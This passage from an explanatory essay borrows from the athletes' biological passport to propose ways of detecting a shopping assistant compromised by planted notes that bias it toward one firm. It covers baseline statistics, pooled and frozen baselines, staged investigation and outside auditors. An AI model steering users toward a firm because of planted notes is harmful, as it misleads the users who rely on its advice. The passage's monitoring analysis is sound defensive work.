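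Comparing an assistant with its own past would be most useful for detecting sudden changes. It would work poorly for Carol alone, because shopping advice varies much more than blood measurements do. She gets about 39 relevant recommendations in 13 weeks. An honest assistant that names firm X 20% of the time will name it about eight times in that period, and at least 15 times in fewer than 1% of such periods. A compromised assistant that names X 30% of the time will average about 12 and reach 15 in only one period out of six. Pooling users' recommendations would reduce the random variation. However, an athlete keeps the same body for a whole career, while the provider would need a new baseline for every new model.

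The passport's way of handling new athletes is still worth copying. A provider could start each new account with a wide range based on similar users and narrow it as the account's own record grew. Most planted notes would then have to go undetected against two baselines, the user's past and the behaviour of other people's assistants. Frozen copies of old ranges, like the frozen baselines Khilar recommends, would help expose a slow bias.

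An alarm from any of these baselines is only a reason to look further. *The Critical Power Model as a Potential Tool for Anti-doping* notes that a suspicious passport can prompt direct tests for a drug, and can also serve as evidence when no test has found one. *Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* warns that atypical results in direct tests can have innocent causes, such as kidney disease or hard exercise. When an alarm concerns a doctor, Spiegelhalter and Best recommend a cautious investigation in several stages to understand the reason for it before anyone treats it as an accusation. A provider could first check whether price changes or model updates explain the alarm, then test the assistant with the suspicious user's notes removed, and only then ask which employees had access.

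The provider's own staff can do most of this work quickly because they have the logs. But the Reid & Rudiger case shows why they should not be the only people alerted. If the provider earns the commissions, its managers have the same reason to ignore the figures as a chief executive whose own accounts are on the examiner's list. An outside auditor should receive the figures at the same time and have the publishing authority that Lange proposes.
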